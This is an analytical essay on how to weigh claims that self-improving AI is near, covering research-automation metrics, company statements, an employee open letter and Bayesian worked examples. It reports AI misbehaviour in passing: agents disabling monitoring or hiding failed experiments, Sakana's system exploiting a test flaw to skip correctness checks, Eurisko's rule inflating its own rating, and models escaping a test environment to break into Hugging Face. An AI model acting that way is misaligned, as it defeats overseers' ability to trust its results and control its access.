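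Records of researchers' time would show which work still needs people. If AI takes over coding first and the choice of experiments a year or two later, the hours people spend on each should fall in that order. If further automation depends on a missing insight, coding hours may shrink toward zero while people spend a growing share of their time choosing experiments and checking results. Such records have an advantage over surveys of uplift because researchers only have to report what they did last week, not estimate how long it would have taken without AI.

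Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up AI capabilities work more than safety work. Companies could help answer this by reporting spending and time separately for the two kinds of team. If agents took over most capability experiments while safety researchers still did nearly everything by hand, new models would arrive faster than people could learn to control them.

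Counts of subversion incidents, such as an agent disabling monitoring or hiding a failed experiment from its supervisors, would show whether human oversight is keeping up with the agents. A rising count could mean that agents are behaving worse, that a company has more of them, or that it has become better at detecting subversion. Companies should therefore publish how much of their agents' work they reviewed along with the number of incidents. Ten incidents found in 1% of the work would be much more worrying than ten found in all of it.

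## How to judge a claim that a breakthrough is near

Most people first hear that self-improving AI is close from an announcement, an interview or an open letter, often months before outsiders can measure anything. Such statements are evidence only to the extent that people would be less likely to make them if no breakthrough were near. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* reports that Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, ended a two-hour product launch by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", by which he meant "the era that we're in". He could have said this whether self-improving AI was one year away or thirty, so it is very weak evidence about the date.

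### What became of earlier claims

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for finding new rules. Its fleet designs won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982, under changed rules. But Lenat had weeded out its bad ideas between runs, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. One of Eurisko's rules earned a high rating by listing itself as a creator of other successful rules. Lenat later decided that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and he spent the following decades on a project to supply it by hand.

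In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write chip-level code that made common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster. Because Sakana had published the code, outside programmers could run it, and within days they found that some of it was slower than the code it replaced. The system had found a flaw in Sakana's test that let it avoid the check for correct answers, and Sakana acknowledged the mistake.

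Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has held up better. People give it a problem and a way to score answers, and language models then write and revise programs, building on the best ones. Geeky Gadgets' *Alpha Evolve* presented it as a pioneer of recursive self-improvement. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, Google said AlphaEvolve had made one piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster, cutting total training time by about 1%.

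Those two figures also show how much more training time could be saved by speeding up this code. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that saved 1% of the training time, the code originally accounted for about 5% of it, so even infinitely fast code would save only about 5%. To speed up training much more, AlphaEvolve would have to find similar savings in many other places, and people would have to direct it to them.

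Three cases are too few to estimate how often such claims are false, and people are more likely to remember the embarrassing ones. Still, only Sakana's involved a false result. Eurisko won its tournaments and AlphaEvolve saved training time, so showing that a system works doesn't settle whether it is a step toward self-improving AI.

### Google's statements in October 2026

On October 14, in a discussion of the new Gemini 4 Argon model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to therandomarchivist. But Google DeepMind's October safety report on the same model found no significant speedup.

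iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) compares the two and gives more of the report's evidence. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in an internal test. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Google DeepMind's capability index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the data don't establish that progress sped up, but they don't rule out a moderate speedup either. The report also relied on a survey of 12 senior staff, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

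Brin and the report could both be right, as Brin may have meant only that AI helps build better models. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that self-improvement in this looser sense had been going on for years, because researchers used one generation of models to write code for the next.

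Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, emphasized different things to different audiences. In an interview with Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, he said Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* reports that he told investors on October 28 that he expected "continued acceleration because of RSI" over the next twelve months. The statements are compatible, but each suited its audience. Kantrowitz had asked whether people should worry about AI escaping control, so a distant end state was reassuring. The investors were worried about costs. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was due to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026. Faster progress would help to justify that spending.

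Large investments in self-improving AI show that informed people take the possibility seriously, but not that they think it is likely. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called the industry's record investment essentially a bet on recursive self-improvement, according to Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026). Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a startup founded to pursue it. But a bet can be sensible even if it will probably lose. If success would pay back 20 times the stake, an investor comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of success is above 5%. Data centers would also earn money from ordinary AI services even if self-improvement never came.

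### Jack Clark's 60%

The forecast by Anthropic's Jack Clark is much more specific. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a 30% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. He said he based this view mainly on public information, so readers can check the evidence instead of trusting that he has inside knowledge.

Some of that evidence is impressive. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and a preview of Claude Mythos made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would be expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the models started from unoptimized code, and the waste in a program can be removed only once. The result shows that the models are good engineers, but not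 that they could keep finding gains that large in code that experts have already improved.

Clark also included evidence against his forecast. He wrote that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas, though he doubted that it needed to. He also thought it a slightly bad sign that AI hadn't produced a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. He wrote this in May, before most of the year's major mathematical results, which make that concern less convincing now.

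Clark has incentives to be optimistic. He helped found a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and his forecast makes its work sound momentous. But he gave a probability with a date, which can embarrass him later, and he said what he would conclude if he was wrong. If automated research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he expects the reason will be a fundamental deficiency in the current approach that requires a new invention to fix.

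That commitment reveals more about his views than the 60% does. Suppose he is 65% sure that current methods are enough, and 92% sure that, if they are, they will succeed by the end of 2028. Multiplying these gives 60%. If the date then passed without success, the chance that current methods are enough would fall to

(0.65 × 0.08) ÷ 0.40 = 13%.

But he could also get 60% by being 90% sure that current methods are enough and giving them a two-in-three chance of succeeding by then. A miss would then leave him 75% sure that they are enough but slow. Clark's conclusion about a miss makes sense only with numbers like the first set, so he seems to think there is about a one-in-three chance that a new idea is needed. That puts him closer to the insight view than you would guess from his 60% forecast.

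The paper Clark co-wrote with Chan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others is more cautious. It calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. Academics with no stake in either company also had to agree to that wording.

### The statement by 1,224 employees

The employees' statement of July 2026 contains no date or probability. The signers say only that leading AI companies "believe" automation could be close (Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Someone who thought automation was ten years away could still sign that, as long as they agreed that their employer might think otherwise and that governments should prepare.

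The signers also vary in what they know. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, who see unreleased models and research results. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, also lists recruiters and sales staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the same day, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The difference might mean that people at Anthropic see more reason for concern, but Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which made signing easier for everyone else there. People who didn't sign aren't necessarily skeptics, since many may not have seen the statement or may dislike petitions.

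Events other than research progress affected the number of people who signed. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone could have signed because the incident frightened them, without changing their mind about when AI research will be automated.

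Critics accused the signers of hyping their products or seeking regulations that would favor their employers. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right, but sincere people can still make the same mistake, especially if they work in the same buildings and read the same internal messages.

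### Warnings and sales talk

A warning that could hurt the speaker usually deserves more weight than a sales pitch, because fewer people would give it if it were false. Suppose an executive would announce that self-improvement was near in 90% of cases where it was true and 60% of cases where it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. An employee who would have to give up valuable shares to issue a warning might do so in 10% of cases where it was true and 1% where it wasn't, a ratio of 10. The employee would usually stay silent either way, but a warning from one would be much stronger evidence than the executive's announcement.

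Speaking out can do real harm to the speaker. In written Senate testimony, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called on AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with pay they have already earned. Signers of the 2026 statement faced less danger because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. They also asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so their companies could support the request without slowing down. The 267 people who had signed anonymously by the end of the first day may still have seen some personal risk, and they gained no publicity by signing.

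Portfolio's *Az emberiség életével játszanak* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a September essay to call on leading companies to accept slower development of their most powerful models, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI later backed him. His proposal appears to go against his company's interests, though a slowdown that bound every company could also protect the leaders from competitors. Amodei also made a more useful claim, because others could check it. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. METR's later assessment of Anthropic broadly supported him, which is a reason to give his next claim of this kind somewhat more weight.

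Field suggests two ways for governments to get better testimony. Congress could question company leaders under oath, which would make false claims riskier. A government body could also run regular anonymous interviews with AI researchers, so that they could speak honestly with less risk to themselves.

### Four questions to ask

1. What exactly does the speaker say will happen, and when? In October 2026, a report by the company Gladstone AI gave the views of researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声* wrote that most of them thought recursive self-improvement could begin in 3 to 12 months. iXBT wrote that they expected it to begin in full within that time. The first version might come true with a modest speedup, while the second would require AI that needs no researchers.

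2. How often do people in the speaker's position make such claims when they are false? A company that announces a breakthrough with every new model provides less evidence each time. It also matters whether the speaker has made similar claims before and what became of them.

3. Has anyone without a stake in the answer tested the claim? The tester should choose the problems, keep them secret beforehand, and see the failures as well as the successes. If the company controls what the tester may publish, readers should find out what it removed.

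4. How large is the gain, and does it make the next one easier? Suppose an AI system makes research 10% more productive, the improved system adds another 5%, the next adds 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but all of them together come to only about 21%. If each improvement led to another of at least 10%, there would be no such limit. One successful round can't distinguish these cases, so a company that claims to have a self-sustaining loop should show at least two or three rounds.

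### A worked example

Suppose a company says that its new system will be able to design and train a better successor without human help within a year. Before the announcement, a reader thought there was a 5% chance of this, which is odds of 5 to 95. The reader judges that the company would be three times as likely to make the announcement if it were true as if it were false. The new odds are

(5 ÷ 95) × 3 = 0.158,

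which is a probability of about 14%. Even a claim that deserves to be taken seriously leaves the reader thinking it is probably wrong.

An independent laboratory then asks the system to improve a small model in several rounds, using problems the company has never seen. The reader thinks the system has an 80% chance of passing if the company's claim is true and an 8% chance if it is false, a ratio of ten. If the system passes, the odds that the claim is true become 0.158 × 10 = 1.58, or a probability of about 61%. If it fails, the reader multiplies the odds by 0.22 instead, the ratio of the two chances of failing (20% and 92%), and the probability falls to about 3%, lower than before the announcement.

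The starting point matters a great deal:

| Before the announcement | After the announcement | If the system passes | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% | 3% |
| 20% | 43% | 88% | 14% |

Two readers can agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions if their initial estimates differed. They could compare those estimates with published forecasts for the same milestone and period.

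The most dangerous mistake is to count one piece of evidence several times. If three executives at the company repeat the announcement and the reader triples the odds each time, a probability of 5% becomes 59%, almost as high as after the independent test. But all three probably rely on the same internal results, so the second and third add very little. The same is true of a thousand signatures if most signers know only what their colleagues have told them.

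### Claims that a breakthrough is far off

People who say confidently that self-improving AI is decades away should answer the same questions. They should say which milestone they mean, because a skeptic about fully autonomous research could be right even if AI soon writes all the code. Their track record also matters, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI in recent years. Some skeptics also have a stake in their forecasts, because they sell a rival technology or have built a reputation on doubting this one.

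Confidence that a claim is false also needs evidence. Lowering the claim's probability from 5% to 0.1% would take evidence about 53 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. One failure on the test in the example would lower 5% only to about 1%. Getting below 0.1% would take three such failures, and they would have to be independent, which three attempts by the same model are not. A failure is also weaker evidence about the future once a better model is available.

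Thickstun told CityNews that attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. This seems a fair description of past attempts, but it would support a long delay only if newer systems kept failing in the same way. The lack of a public example of AI that runs its own research is also only weak evidence that none is close. Sarma and colleagues found that companies don't report systematically on how much of their research AI does or how many improvements come from AI's ideas, so a company could have such a system for some time before outsiders knew.
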